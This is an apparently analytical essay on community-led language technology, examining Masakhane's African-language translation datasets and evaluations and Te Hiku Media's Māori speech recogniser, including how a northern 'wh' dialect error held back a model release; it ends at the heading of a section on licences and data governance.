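| Role | What they do | What goes wrong when they are missing or do not know the language |
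|---|---|---|
| Content creators | Write or record material in the language | There is little text, on few subjects |
| Translators | Translate that material | Sentence pairs are few and often come from one narrow source |
| Curators | Choose and check the text for a dataset | Spelling, encoding and alignment errors go unnoticed |
| Language technologists | Train the models | Developers import methods that do not suit the language or the available computers |
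| Evaluators | Judge the output and report problems | Developers rely on automatic scores that may be unsuitable |

A curator's mistakes can ruin everything that follows, even though the job sounds the least demanding. For *Participatory Translations of Oshiwambo*, Nekoto, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) looked for existing data in Oshiwambo, the most widely spoken African language in Namibia. A large public collection listed one parallel corpus, supposedly in the Oshikwanyama dialect, but the text was in German. Any speaker would have noticed at once, but a developer who saw only file names and sentence counts might have trained a model on it.

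It also matters whether the people in these roles talk to each other. A technologist who notices that a model garbles dates can ask for more sentences with dates, but only if they are in contact with translators. Nekoto and colleagues therefore propose that everyone in the process should either speak the language or come from a country where it is spoken. Where this is impossible, those who know the language should at least be in contact with those who don't.

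The model starts from the assumption that a translation system is worth building. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises Masakhane's success but describes it as an effort driven by technologists, who could have shaped the research goals through an initial dialogue with communities. It also notes that these technologists, unlike most outside developers, will use the tools themselves. Both observations seem right. The founders met at a machine learning school, and the votes came after they had settled on machine translation. A Luo speaker could decide to build a Luo translator, but Luo speakers had never met to discuss whether they wanted one.

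### Songs, theses and parliamentary papers

Nekoto and colleagues give three examples of speakers adding their own knowledge to the data. The first is a series of sessions with Damara speakers in Namibia. Quartz's *The poetic process powering machine translation in Namibia* follows two of the people involved: Wilhelmina Nekoto, a 26-year-old data scientist who speaks Oshiwambo, and Elfriede Gowases, a retired English teacher in her late sixties who speaks Khoekhoegowab.

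Nekoto and Gowases worked on Gowases's porch. Each week they aimed for at least five songs and two traditional processes, or some poems and a recipe. In the wedding season they wrote about how people should conduct a marriage, and at other times about funeral rites, fashion in the 1980s and life under apartheid. When a storm cut off the electricity, Gowases took Nekoto's hand and prayed. Nekoto wrote the prayer down, and they then composed prayers for other occasions and translated them by torchlight.

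By the end of January they had a few hundred sentences, too few for a robust model. Nekoto then moved to Germany. Gowases does not use a computer, so she wrote sentence pairs on paper and a collaborator scanned and emailed them. She contributed the kind of knowledge Masakhane wanted, but she could hardly take part in a community that met on Slack and voted online. The 2020 paper does not list her by name as an author, although ∀ presumably includes her.

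Participants in Nigeria translated their own writings, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. They wanted models trained on accessible material that represented their culture.

The South African example is different because the text already existed. Parliament publishes material in the country's languages, but it was hidden behind internal tools. A translator who worked at parliament met a language technologist through the network. The translator knew where the documents were, and together they got the texts out.

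These efforts seem to have had little effect on the network's results in 2020. The Igbo and Yoruba models that volunteers evaluated were trained on JW300. The list of published models includes none for Khoekhoegowab and none whose label mentions parliamentary text. Nekoto and colleagues add that some training data came from participants, but do not say which models used it. The three examples therefore show how cultural knowledge can get into a dataset, but not whether it improves machine translation.

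Nekoto's later Oshiwambo project did produce a model. She ran a paid eight-day workshop for eleven students and unemployed people aged 22 to 41. In each session the group discussed a theme, such as totems or home remedies, until they agreed on how to write the important words. If they could not agree, they phoned a language teacher or an elder. Each participant then took one word and had two minutes to write as many sentences with it as possible, with English translations. On one day, veterans came to answer questions about traditional processes. The group wrote about 13,000 sentences, and 5,419 of them had been through revision when the results were published.

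A general model that could translate between 100 languages scored 0.35 BLEU on these sentences, which means it could not translate them at all. After fine-tuning on the workshop data, it scored 24.21. A small model trained from scratch on the workshop data and 1,000 other sentences scored 8.92. A model trained first on Namibia's constitution and then on the workshop data scored only 5.97.

The last comparison does not prove that culturally relevant text is better, because the constitution was also in a different dialect, came to fewer than 800 sentences, and had sentences about five times as long. Any of these could explain the difference. The 24.21 is also inflated, because the team shuffled the workshop's sentences before setting some aside as a test. A model could therefore train on one of a participant's sentences about a word and be tested on another.

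Nekoto and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences in their Oshiwambo data are short and simple, partly because the participants' generation has lost some of the language. They would like a system that can translate contracts, since people who speak little English now depend on interpreters who may cheat them. This would require longer and harder texts from elders.

### What the network produced in 2020

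By the time of its main paper in 2020, Masakhane had over 400 participants and had published 46 benchmarks. A benchmark here is a trained model together with its settings, test sentences and score. The benchmarks were voluntary contributions from 33 participants, a number that gives a better idea of the active core than the total headcount. Nekoto and colleagues count 39 African languages with a model that translates from English, but their own list has 33 languages, several with two models trained on different data.

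Some of the models were very weak. On the automatic test, the English-to-Amharic model scored 2.03 BLEU and the better of two Zulu models scored 4.87, while the model for Tshivenda, a South African language, scored 49.57. Scores depended heavily on the training text. A Kiswahili model trained on JW300 scored 48.94, and one trained on another corpus scored 3.60. The test sentences came from JW300, which put models trained on other text at a disadvantage.

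For a third of the languages, the network also asked speakers to evaluate translations. Eleven volunteers evaluated 707 translations into nine languages in ten days, although the numbers of sentences given for each language add up to 747. They post-edited each translation, correcting it until it was acceptable. The English originals came from a COVID-19 survey with 39 questions and statements, and from a selection of TED talks. Volunteers often asked relatives or friends which wording was best. In Igbo they had to type accented letters without a suitable keyboard, and they had to decide whether to borrow English words for technical terms such as "data".

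The project published the first human evaluations of machine translation for many of these languages. It also changed how much people could learn from the automatic scores, as a few rows of the results show.

| Language | Training pairs | BLEU, JW300 test | BLEU after correction, COVID | Edits per word, COVID | BLEU after correction, TED | Edits per word, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | 1.11 | – | – |
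| Hausa, first evaluator | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 | 0.71 | 20.42 | 0.73 |
| Hausa, second evaluator | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.56 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 0.85 | 33.74 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 0.09 | 49.22 | 0.51 |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | – | 60.47 | 0.32 |

"BLEU after correction" compares the machine's output with the volunteer's corrected version. "Edits per word" is the number of words the volunteer inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the corrected text, so lower is better. It can exceed 1 when the volunteer has to discard almost all of the output, as happened with Dendi, a language of Benin and its neighbours. Dendi's automatic score of 22.30 did not predict how bad the survey translations would be.

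### Igbo and Yoruba

The Igbo and Yoruba models had nearly the same amount of training data, and their automatic scores were four points apart. On the COVID survey, the Yoruba model scored 85.92 and the Igbo model 11.94. The Yoruba volunteer made about nine edits per hundred words, and the Igbo volunteer made about 85.

The Yoruba model's COVID score is more than double its JW300 score, but this doesn't show that the model translates public health text better than scripture, because the two scores measure different things. The JW300 score compares the output with a translation written by someone who hadn't seen it, while the COVID score compares the output with a corrected copy of itself. Suppose a machine produces "Did you have fever this week?" An independent translator might have written "Have you been feverish over the past seven days?", which has so little overlap with the machine's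 sentence that the BLEU score would be low. A post-editor would only add "a" before "fever", and the same machine sentence would score much higher because nearly all of it matched.

Scores after correction therefore tend to be higher. This makes Igbo's fall from 34.85 to 11.94 more worrying, because the easier comparison should have raised its score. It also makes Yoruba's rise weak evidence of better translation. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the JW300 test overestimates quality for every language except Yoruba. Kiswahili is also an exception in their figures, since it scored higher on the TED talks than on JW300, but the general warning about relying on one religious test set is sound.

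Comparing the two languages with each other is fairer, since both volunteers corrected translations of the same 39 items. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to dialect. Igbo varies a great deal from place to place, and the training data mixes its varieties, so the model's output does too. The volunteer had to write the corrections in one variety, so every word from another counted as an error, even if most Igbo speakers would have understood it. Two careful volunteers from different towns could each correct the same translation accurately for their own variety and still give it very different scores.

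This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. A model that mixes dialects should do so on any subject, yet the TED talk translations needed almost the same amount of correction in both languages, 0.55 edits per word for Igbo and 0.51 for Yoruba. Perhaps medical vocabulary differs more between Igbo dialects than everyday words do. The Yoruba volunteer may also have been more lenient with the survey, or the Igbo volunteer stricter. One set of corrections for each language isn't enough to separate the model's quality from the volunteer's standards.

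Hausa is the only language for which two people corrected the same survey. Their average scores were almost identical, but they agreed only moderately about which translations were bad. Their scores for individual sentences had a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that they ranked the sentences in the same order. For Igbo, a second volunteer with a different dialect would have been more useful than another hundred sentences from the first.

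### Was the project an experiment?

Nekoto and colleagues present the whole of Masakhane as an experiment. They hypothesize that participatory research can help develop translation for languages with little data. Their method is the set of tools and habits that brought people together. The outcomes are the number and variety of participants and languages; the models, evaluations and publications; and the health of the community. They judge the community's health partly from a small survey of participants.

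Nekoto and colleagues had no comparison group. They did not need one to show that participatory research *can* work, because a single success is enough for that, and Masakhane was a success by any ordinary standard. But they also expect participation to let researchers improve translation "faster and more effectively". Testing that would require a comparison, and they did not time another team or look at what a different approach would have produced with the same resources.

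Comparing African translation research before and after 2019 does not solve the problem either, because too much changed at once. JW300 and the beginner-friendly software that the notebook used both came out in 2019. VentureBeat's report mentions two other new projects on African language data from the same month, one of them a dataset competition that a Masakhane member helped run.

The human evaluation is the strongest evidence that participation made a difference, though Nekoto and colleagues present it as a demonstration and not as the main result. Three engineers in California with the notebook and JW300 could probably have trained most of the 46 models in a few weeks without knowing any of the languages, and the automatic scores would have been about the same. But they could not have found speakers of nine languages to correct the output within ten days, and they would not have known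 that their Dendi model was useless.

Researchers could properly test whether a network of speakers builds better translation systems than an outside team. They could take twenty languages with similar amounts of text and randomly assign half to a network of speakers and half to an outside team, with equal money and computing time. Speakers who belonged to neither group would then correct the translations without knowing which group's system had produced them. The test would be expensive, and it would be awkward to tell a willing group of speakers that their language had been assigned to the outside team.

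Birhane and colleagues would probably object that this misses most of the value of participation. They argue that its benefits, such as new skills, contacts and a sense of empowerment, come gradually and are hard to measure or attribute, and that blunt measures like cost-benefit analysis make such work look wasteful. This is a good reason to follow participants over several years, but it does not help determine whether participation produces better translations.

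### From scripture to paid translators

The network soon stopped depending on volunteers and religious texts. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go A Long Way!*, Adelani, Alabi and colleagues (2022) assembled news translations for 16 African languages. Five already had suitable data, and the team created new data for the other eleven. For each of these, native speakers collected English or French articles from local newspapers, and professional translators worked through 5,000 to 8,000 sentences over one to four months. Other native speakers then checked the results. A coordinator for each language kept the translators and checkers in touch, and everyone was paid.

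The team moved away from JW300 partly because its Luo and Luganda texts were no longer available by 2022, and used the Bible for those two languages instead. Translating news also had practical value, since African news appears almost entirely in English, French and Arabic. Adelani and colleagues found that a general model needed only about 2,000 good sentence pairs to become noticeably better at a new language, so a team with a modest budget could build a useful system.

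The meaning of "participatory" changed over time. In 2020 it meant that people without research training could help define the problem, build the models and interpret the results. Adelani and colleagues later called their process participatory because everyone who worked on the corpus was a native speaker who knew the society. This is a good rule for getting accurate translations, but it only concerns who does the work. A professional translator who receives a batch of newspaper sentences has no more say over the project than one who works for a company. The arrangement is more reliable and fairer to contributors than unpaid evening work on Slack, but it gives them less control than the original idea did.

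The articles were local but written in English or French, so the African-language side consists of translations. In the Oshiwambo workshop, people wrote in their own language first, which is slower but more likely to capture things that no English-language journalist would think to write about.

Meanwhile the network branched out from translation. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) covers named entity recognition, in which software finds names and dates in a text. In "Amina flew to Lagos on Monday", it should mark Amina as a person, Lagos as a place and Monday as a date. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger dataset covering 20 languages. Its training sets have roughly 1,000 to 8,000 sentences each, according to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026). MasakhaPOS, from 2023, labels parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. *GhanaNLP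 Parallel Corpora* (2026) calls it the largest dataset of its kind for African languages, though most of its training sets have fewer than 1,000 sentences. MasakhaNEWS sorts news stories by topic.

Researchers built these datasets largely to train small models for a single task, but they now also use them to test large general ones. *AfroBench* (2023) instructs a large language model to behave like a linguist, gives it a sentence from MasakhaNER and checks which names it finds. Speakers' labels remain useful for such tests even if nobody trains a model on them again, because the tests need correct answers to compare the model's against.

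By September 2025 Masakhane had 359 models and 25 datasets on Hugging Face, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) says that the translation project does not record the size, licence, format or subject matter of its datasets, so researchers have to download each one to find out. This overstates the problem for the news corpus, since Adelani and colleagues list its sources and sentence counts by language, but gaps in documentation are predictable when dozens of people upload their own work.

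### Who sets the priorities now

Part of Masakhane now makes grants. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the network's research foundation, has a director and staff who manage grants and finance. The Hub chose four grantees from its 2025 call for proposals, as The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* reported. In January 2026 it invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages.

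The Hub decided in advance what kinds of projects it wanted. ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa’s digital language gap* describes a request for voice recordings in 18 languages, with a balance of men and women. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) lists two other requests, one for tests of how well AI works in everyday African settings and one for collections that combine images, text and speech for 40 languages. Text translation, the network's original purpose, is no longer the main concern. TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals* reports that Chenai Chair, the Hub's director, wants the work to focus on women, rural communities and the elderly. That focus would bring in more people like Gowases. However, only non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions could apply, so an individual speaker needed the backing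 of an organisation.

In May 2026 the Hub launched a second programme, LINGUA Africa, with larger partners: Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. It drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, and the organisers announced 26 winners at that year's Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos (Brittle Paper, *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa*, 2026). The projects fall into three categories: data; models and tools; and applications in fields such as health. They cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, 2026).

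Microsoft says the programme favours projects that connect language resources to practical uses and community outcomes. Applicants also had to show strong community engagement, as iAfrica reported when the call opened. Microsoft thanks the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane for helping to evaluate and select the winners. Masakhane therefore has a role in the selection, but shares it with a large foundation and two of the world's largest technology companies, or their charitable arms. It is hard to tell from outside how much the network's ordinary members influenced the categories.

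Most of the grantees are African organisations with their own ideas, and the 800 applications suggest that many people wanted the grants. But funders now set the categories before speakers propose projects. In 2020, a Kamba speaker who wanted a Kamba translator could train one using the notebook, and someone did. In 2026, a speaker whose idea fits none of the categories must either persuade a funder to widen them or work unpaid, as the first members did.

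## Te Hiku Media and Papa Reo: a case report from Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a radio station, had recorded Māori speakers for about 25 years before it built a speech recogniser. It already had language material, whereas Masakhane's founders were machine learning researchers looking for text in their own languages. Very few people, however, could transcribe Te Hiku's recordings.

The station works from Kaitaia, a town in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to the region's five iwi (Māori tribes). Te Hiku's history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), dates the station's founding to 10 December 1990. New Zealand had made te reo Māori an official language three years earlier, after more than a century of working against it. An 1867 law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools shamed or beat pupils who spoke Māori. According to Pulitzer Center's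 *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation.

Te Hiku's staff took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings and to the openings of ancestral houses. On one programme, Tūnganekore (Cissy) Midtgard interviewed elders who were native speakers. The subjects varied because the main purpose was to let listeners hear the Māori spoken in the region. The archive also has a recording of Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late 19th century. Her grandson, Peter-Lucas Jones, became Te Hiku's chief executive in 2012. Keoni Mahelona, a Hawaiian with a background in engineering, became its chief technology officer.

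On 30 May 2013, Te Hiku met elders and other native speakers at a marae, a Māori meeting place. The meeting passed two resolutions committing the station to digital work, and the elders confirmed its mission of spreading the Māori particular to the Far North. This regional focus later affected a decision about software.

Radio alone could not fulfil the mission, because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region. Facebook's and YouTube's terms would have given the companies rights over the archive, so Jones and Mahelona built their own website and launched it in 2014. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, counted 3,500 hours of audio added since then, plus an older archive of about 1,600 recordings on videotape and cassette. He called the 3,500 hours "semi-labeled", meaning that the station had noted the language, speakers and topics. These notes help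 listeners find interviews, but training a speech recogniser requires transcripts.

Mahelona finds the term "low-resource" insulting to a community whose native speakers are still alive, and prefers "under-resourced". His archive supports the distinction, since te reo Māori had speakers and thousands of hours of recorded speech but lacked transcripts and people with the time and skill to make them.

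### Ten days of reading aloud

In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show a transcript beside each video. Learners would be able to point at an unfamiliar expression, including one used only in the Far North, and see what it meant. Transcribing was very slow, and few people knew the language well enough to do it. Mahelona, with voice assistants such as Siri in mind, started looking into speech recognition to produce the transcripts, but he needed existing transcripts to build the tool.

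Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, Te Hiku's chief operating officer, solved this by preparing sentences that covered the full range of sounds in the language and asking people to record themselves reading them. The sentence on the screen served as the transcript, so nobody had to type one. Many learners who could not have transcribed an elder's speech could read a Māori sentence aloud well enough, so the project could use thousands of learners instead of a few experts.

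In 2018 Te Hiku turned the recording into a competition, as part of a project called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). The organisers contacted every Māori group they could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days roughly 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. The average person recorded about 80 sentences, or seven and a half minutes of speech, while Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, recorded 4,000 sentences.

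The prize came to about $16 per hour of speech, so it can't have been much of a wage. Komene told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that Te Hiku had promised to look after the recordings as a guardian while contributors kept ownership, a principle also found in its Kaitiakitanga licence. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined after seeing the project on social media, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it. He may well be right, given how long the station had worked with its listeners, but no outside company offered the same prize to the same teams, so there is no direct test of his view. Rivalry between canoe clubs probably also accounts for some of the 310 hours.

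Using learners lowered the quality of some recordings. By 2022 the Kōrero Māori collection had grown to 505 hours. Reviewers had checked 148 of them, and Mahelona reports that 17% were poor, for example because the reader mispronounced something. Some of these poor recordings are still useful, since transcription software has to recognise learners' speech too, but a tool meant to pass on the sound of native speakers should not be trained on them. The recordings were also much tidier than real speech. They averaged under seven seconds, and each contained one person reading one sentence.

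The collection was still large enough for Te Hiku to train its first speech recogniser, which it adapted from DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source system.

### Kaituhi and Rongo

The recogniser's main use is in Kaituhi, a website that drafts transcripts of Māori audio and video. Te Hiku built it with Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand company, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Staff use it to transcribe Te Hiku's broadcasts and archive, including the elders' interviews that started the project.

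Rongo, a pronunciation app for Apple devices, followed in July 2022. The learner listens to a phrase and repeats it, and a model running on the phone immediately shows which words need more practice. The app's 24 lessons introduce new sounds one after another. Te Hiku Media designed it for people who avoid speaking Māori because they fear getting it wrong in front of others. Jones told NIRS News, an Australian Indigenous news service, that the app was also meant to remove the influence of English from Māori pronunciation. He accepts that languages change naturally, but regards this change as a result of assimilation.

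Kaituhi should recognise as many pronunciations as possible and write them all in the standard spelling, while Rongo has to treat some pronunciations as mistakes. Someone has to decide which ones, and an engineer who doesn't speak Māori can't tell whether an unusual sound is a learner's error or part of an elder's dialect.

A reviewer for Consumer NZ, an independent consumer organisation, liked Rongo's emphasis on learning through speaking. Testing whether Rongo improves pronunciation would require recording learners before and after its 24 lessons and asking native speakers to compare the recordings.

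### The development cycle

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how Te Hiku improves its recogniser. Two or three data and language specialists work with three or four data scientists and engineers. Nine of the eleven people on Te Hiku's data science project are Indigenous.

1. The specialists select recordings to suit the purpose. For a model of native speech they pick native speakers from the archive. For a general transcriber they balance men and women, ages, tribes, and native and second-language speakers. They leave out offensive material, and knowledge that only certain people should have.
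2. They transcribe each recording or check its transcript, and confirm that it is suitable before it enters a training or test set.
3. The engineers train a new version of the model.
4. They run it on a set of labelled sentences that Te Hiku put together as a benchmark, and compare its word error rate (WER) with that of the current version.
5. The engineers study the scores, while the specialists read the transcripts against the correct text.
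6. Both groups meet to discuss what went wrong, which failures to fix and how.
7. If the specialists think the model is not ready, it goes back for more work. Otherwise Te Hiku releases it.

Step 5 matters because the two readings sometimes disagree. The specialists have found versions that scored better and wrote worse Māori, and the reverse.

Many language projects hire native speakers only for the second step. At Te Hiku, they also work on the first step and make the final decision in the seventh. In Nekoto and colleagues' terms, the curators and the evaluators are the same people. This makes faults easier to trace, since a specialist who sees a strange error may remember which recordings could have caused it. But the specialists' own habits and blind spots can also get into both the training data and the test. If they consistently mishear a word, the model will learn their version, and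 it will be marked correct on the benchmark.

### From 27% to 10%

Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and its word error rate (WER) fell from 27% to 10%. But Te Hiku also replaced DeepSpeech, which processes sound in order and carries a running summary forward, with a newer design called a Conformer. A Conformer combines one mechanism for short, local patterns of sound with another that can use information from anywhere in the recording. To separate the effects of the data and the design, the team would have had to train the old design on 5,000 hours and the new one on 400. Te Hiku wanted a better recogniser and had little reason to run that experiment, so it is unclear how much of the large improvement came from the extra data.

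The Kōrero Māori readings make up a small part of the 5,000 hours. Some of the rest is English, which Te Hiku added so that the recogniser could handle both languages.

Other published figures don't fully match this history. The Pulitzer Center's report gives the first model an accuracy of 86%. If accuracy means 100% minus WER, this implies a WER of 14%, about half of the 27% that Leoni and colleagues start from. The two figures may reflect different model versions, test sentences or ways of counting errors. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a blog post by NVIDIA, whose chips and software Te Hiku uses, gives 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. The first of these is close to Leoni and colleagues' final figure. The second implies more than twice as many errors when speakers mix the languages. Nobody has shown that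 the 86% and 92% figures measure the same thing, so the difference between them should not be read as progress.

### How "whakamua" became "haka mua"

Leoni and colleagues follow one release from start to finish. It began with a fault in interviews, where the model often transcribed nothing from the time a second person started speaking until the first speaker resumed.

The specialists built a test for this from a radio news programme. Each segment lasts about four minutes and usually has a presenter and two interview clips, so the voices change several times. They collected 60 minutes of audio and prepared each segment both whole and in pieces of less than 60 seconds, the longest that the training data allows. They put a corrected transcript next to each model transcript, which showed where words were missing.

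The model also had trouble with long numbers. It was supposed to write them in digits, but large numbers were rare in the training data, and some transcripts had spaces after the commas, as in "1, 000, 000". The software splits text into short fragments before learning from it, and stray spaces can make it split the same number in different ways.

To fix the speaker problem, the team joined recordings of different people end to end, along with their transcripts, so that the training data would include many more changes of voice. The new model omitted less text and had a lower WER.

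The specialists then read the new model's transcripts and found two errors that earlier versions had rarely or never made. The more serious one involved the letters "wh". Many Māori speakers pronounce them like an English "f", but native speakers in Te Taitokerau, the northern region that includes Te Hiku's home, commonly say "h". The spelling is the same everywhere, so a northerner who says "hakarongo" (to listen) expects to read "whakarongo". Earlier models had always written it that way, but the new one did so only some of the time. It turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua". *Haka* means dance and *mua* means front or forward, but together they make no sense. Many Māori verbs begin with *whaka-*, so the error could appear in almost any northern conversation.

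The model had also begun to confuse "ko" and "kua", two short words that can come before the verb at the start of a sentence.

| | Northern "wh" | "Ko" and "kua" |
|---|---|---|
| What the new model did | Wrote "haka mua" for "whakamua" | Wrote one word for the other |
| Errors counted by WER | Two (one substitution, one insertion) | One (a substitution) |
| Result | Gibberish | A sentence that is still grammatical |
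| Decision | Repair before release | Repair in a later version |

The overall score can improve even when a new model gets worse at northern verbs. In an invented test of 1,000 words, the old model makes 120 errors, a WER of 12%. Sixty of those errors are words lost when the speaker changes. The new model recovers 50 of the lost words but breaks ten northern verbs in two, which adds 20 errors. That leaves 90 errors, a WER of 9%. Anyone who looked only at the score would release the new model, and northern speakers would get a transcriber that garbled verbs the old one spelled correctly.

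The specialists refused to release it. Leoni and colleagues explain that Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the Far North, and that a lower WER does not outweigh how the software represents them. They call the northern "wh" a "necessary" condition, meaning it has to work before release. They judged that the confusion of "ko" and "kua" met a "sufficient" condition, by which they seem to mean that the output was good enough to release. Either word gave a grammatical sentence, and the team did not expect the confusion to upset anyone.

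A historian using the archive might rank the two errors in the opposite order. Any competent reader will notice that "haka mua" is wrong and check the recording, but a wrong "ko" in a grammatical sentence gives no sign of an error. The team's ranking makes sense if the main concern is whether the software respects how local people speak, but the second error would deserve more attention than it got if the transcripts were used as evidence of exactly what an elder said.

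### The suspected cause and the repair

The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had recently added to the training data. In English words such as "happy", the sound "h" is written "h". The model already had to learn that a northern "h" can begin either *haka* or a *whaka-* word, depending on the rest of the sentence. With many more examples of "h" written as "h", it may have come to favour the simpler spelling.

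Removing the English would have hurt bilingual transcription, which Te Hiku also wanted. The team instead added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, which includes accents from around the country, and more than 500 hours of artificially assembled speech that switches between the two languages. This corrected the northern spelling and lowered WER again, and the specialists approved the release.

The repair is convincing, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Leoni and colleagues say that the team speculated about it. The team changed two things at once, and either could have accounted for most of the improvement. Retraining the faulty version without the 930 hours would have tested the theory. If the regional recordings did make the difference, 90 well-chosen hours offset a problem that came with ten times as much English, which is useful for communities that will never have thousands of hours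 of recordings. The regional recordings came from the collection that the 2018 competition started, in which ordinary readers recorded their own accents without knowing that anyone would need them for this purpose.

### Cultural knowledge as a release criterion

In this case, cultural knowledge served as a rule for release, whereas companies often describe it as something to consult during design. A model failed if it misspelled northern speakers' words, whatever its average score.

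Calculating WER separately for northern speakers would have exposed the fault without a meeting. Such a test would be worth having, because a computer can run it on every new version, while specialists get tired. But somebody first had to know that the pronunciation existed, that it was normal among native speakers, and that losing it would matter. An engineer who did not know Māori could have missed the error in "haka mua", because both words are real.

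The specialists' authority mattered as much as their knowledge. Māori proofreaders hired by a technology company might spot the same error and report it, but a manager would then weigh their report against the lower WER and the launch date. At Te Hiku, release required the specialists' approval, so they did not have to persuade a manager. The team had also put quality ahead of a launch before the "wh" decision, when it chose not to deploy a synthetic Māori voice that fell short of its quality standard.

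Te Hiku does well on the working test for building with speakers. Māori speakers started the project, changed its design and control the recordings. In the "wh" case, speakers also objected and something changed as a result. Te Hiku's link to other speakers is less direct. Trustees represent the five tribes, and the elders set the mission in 2013, but two or three employees stopped the release. Leoni and colleagues do not mention any consultation outside the organisation about that decision.

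Not all Māori speakers come from the Far North. Each tribe has its own accent and expressions, and a northern station has less reason to notice when a model fails in another region. Te Hiku does include speakers from different tribes in its data, and the regional recordings helped with the repair. Still, when RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, arranged to have archive recordings transcribed with Te Hiku's tools, the terms included a review of how well the tools handled dialects and how accurately they transcribed names no longer in use.

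Everything known about the "wh" decision comes from the people who made it. The paper's seven authors all work for Te Hiku, and they describe a fault that their process caught. They could not have reported faults that the specialists missed. They do not report how many northern words the model got wrong before and after the repair, and no outside speaker compared the versions without knowing which was which.

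Still, readers don't have to take much of the central claim on trust. The paper includes examples of the faulty output, anyone who reads Māori can see the errors, and the way WER is calculated explains how the average could improve at the same time. Te Hiku also had no obvious motive to invent an embarrassing failure in its own model. The conclusion makes a much stronger claim, that the process "guarantees" a positive contribution to reviving the language. A case report about one release can't support that claim, which would require evidence that people speak more Māori, or speak it better, because the tools exist.

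### Papa Reo and other small languages

Te Hiku began Papa Reo in 2020 with seven years of government funding. It planned the project as a platform for many languages, starting with te reo Māori, that smaller Indigenous communities could use to build their own speech recognisers and other tools.

Fine-tuning lets a model that has learned Māori learn a related language from fewer recordings, because Polynesian languages descend from a common ancestor and resemble each other. A researcher from the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. If this means a word error rate of about 30%, the transcripts would need heavy correction, but even a rough transcript is far more useful than an unlabelled tape to someone searching an archive for a place name. The Māori system itself started at a similar level of accuracy.

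The Kōrero Māori app now also collects Hawaiian, Cook Islands Māori and New Zealand English, according to ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. In 2024, Tūreiti Keith of Te Hiku presented work in progress on synthetic Māori and Hawaiian voices that can run on a user's own device (*Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for Te Reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi*).

Languages outside the Polynesian family will be harder to help. Michael and Caroline Running Wolf, Indigenous technologists in North America, say that Te Hiku's success convinced them to attempt speech recognition for Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest with about a dozen remaining speakers. A single Makah word can express a whole English sentence, so methods developed for English may not work. A dozen speakers also can't record as much speech as Te Hiku's 2,500 contributors did in ten days. Jason Edward Lewis,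 who helps organise a network of Indigenous AI researchers, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that most communities are too small for Te Hiku's "happy accidents", such as a Māori data scientist coming across the project on social media.

The reading method also requires people who can read the language. Māori has a standard spelling and thousands of learners who know it. In the mainly oral languages that Bird describes, the best speakers may never have seen their language written down, so a competition like the one in 2018 would exclude them.

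### The project in 2026

Te Hiku is still a broadcaster. Te Māngai Pāho, the agency that funds Māori broadcasting, lists it among the regional news providers that must produce stories, audio and live coverage every week. This weekly output also adds new speech to the archive.

Other archives have begun to try Te Hiku's tools. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) announced that the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound was working with Te Hiku on automatic transcription. The archive's recordings are a harder test than Te Hiku's own broadcasts because they come from elsewhere. According to the announcement, the tool performs very well for Te Hiku's purposes, but this does not establish how well it performs for the archive's.

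Public accuracy figures have barely changed. In December 2025, the notes to an interview with Jones, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), put the recogniser's accuracy at over 90%. In May 2026, Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) still repeated NVIDIA's 92% and 82%. The system may have improved without anyone publishing a new score, so those deciding whether to use it in 2026 should test it on their own recordings, preferably including some in which people interrupt each other or switch to English.

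The same article is mainly about another Māori project, a synthetic voice based on a speaker named Katipa. Keegan, the researcher behind it, has not released the model publicly and is discussing its future with Katipa's three tribes. He wants them, not his university, to be its guardians. Keegan is thus arranging tribal control after building the voice, whereas Te Hiku was tribally owned before it developed its technology.

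## Licences and governance documents: who controls the data

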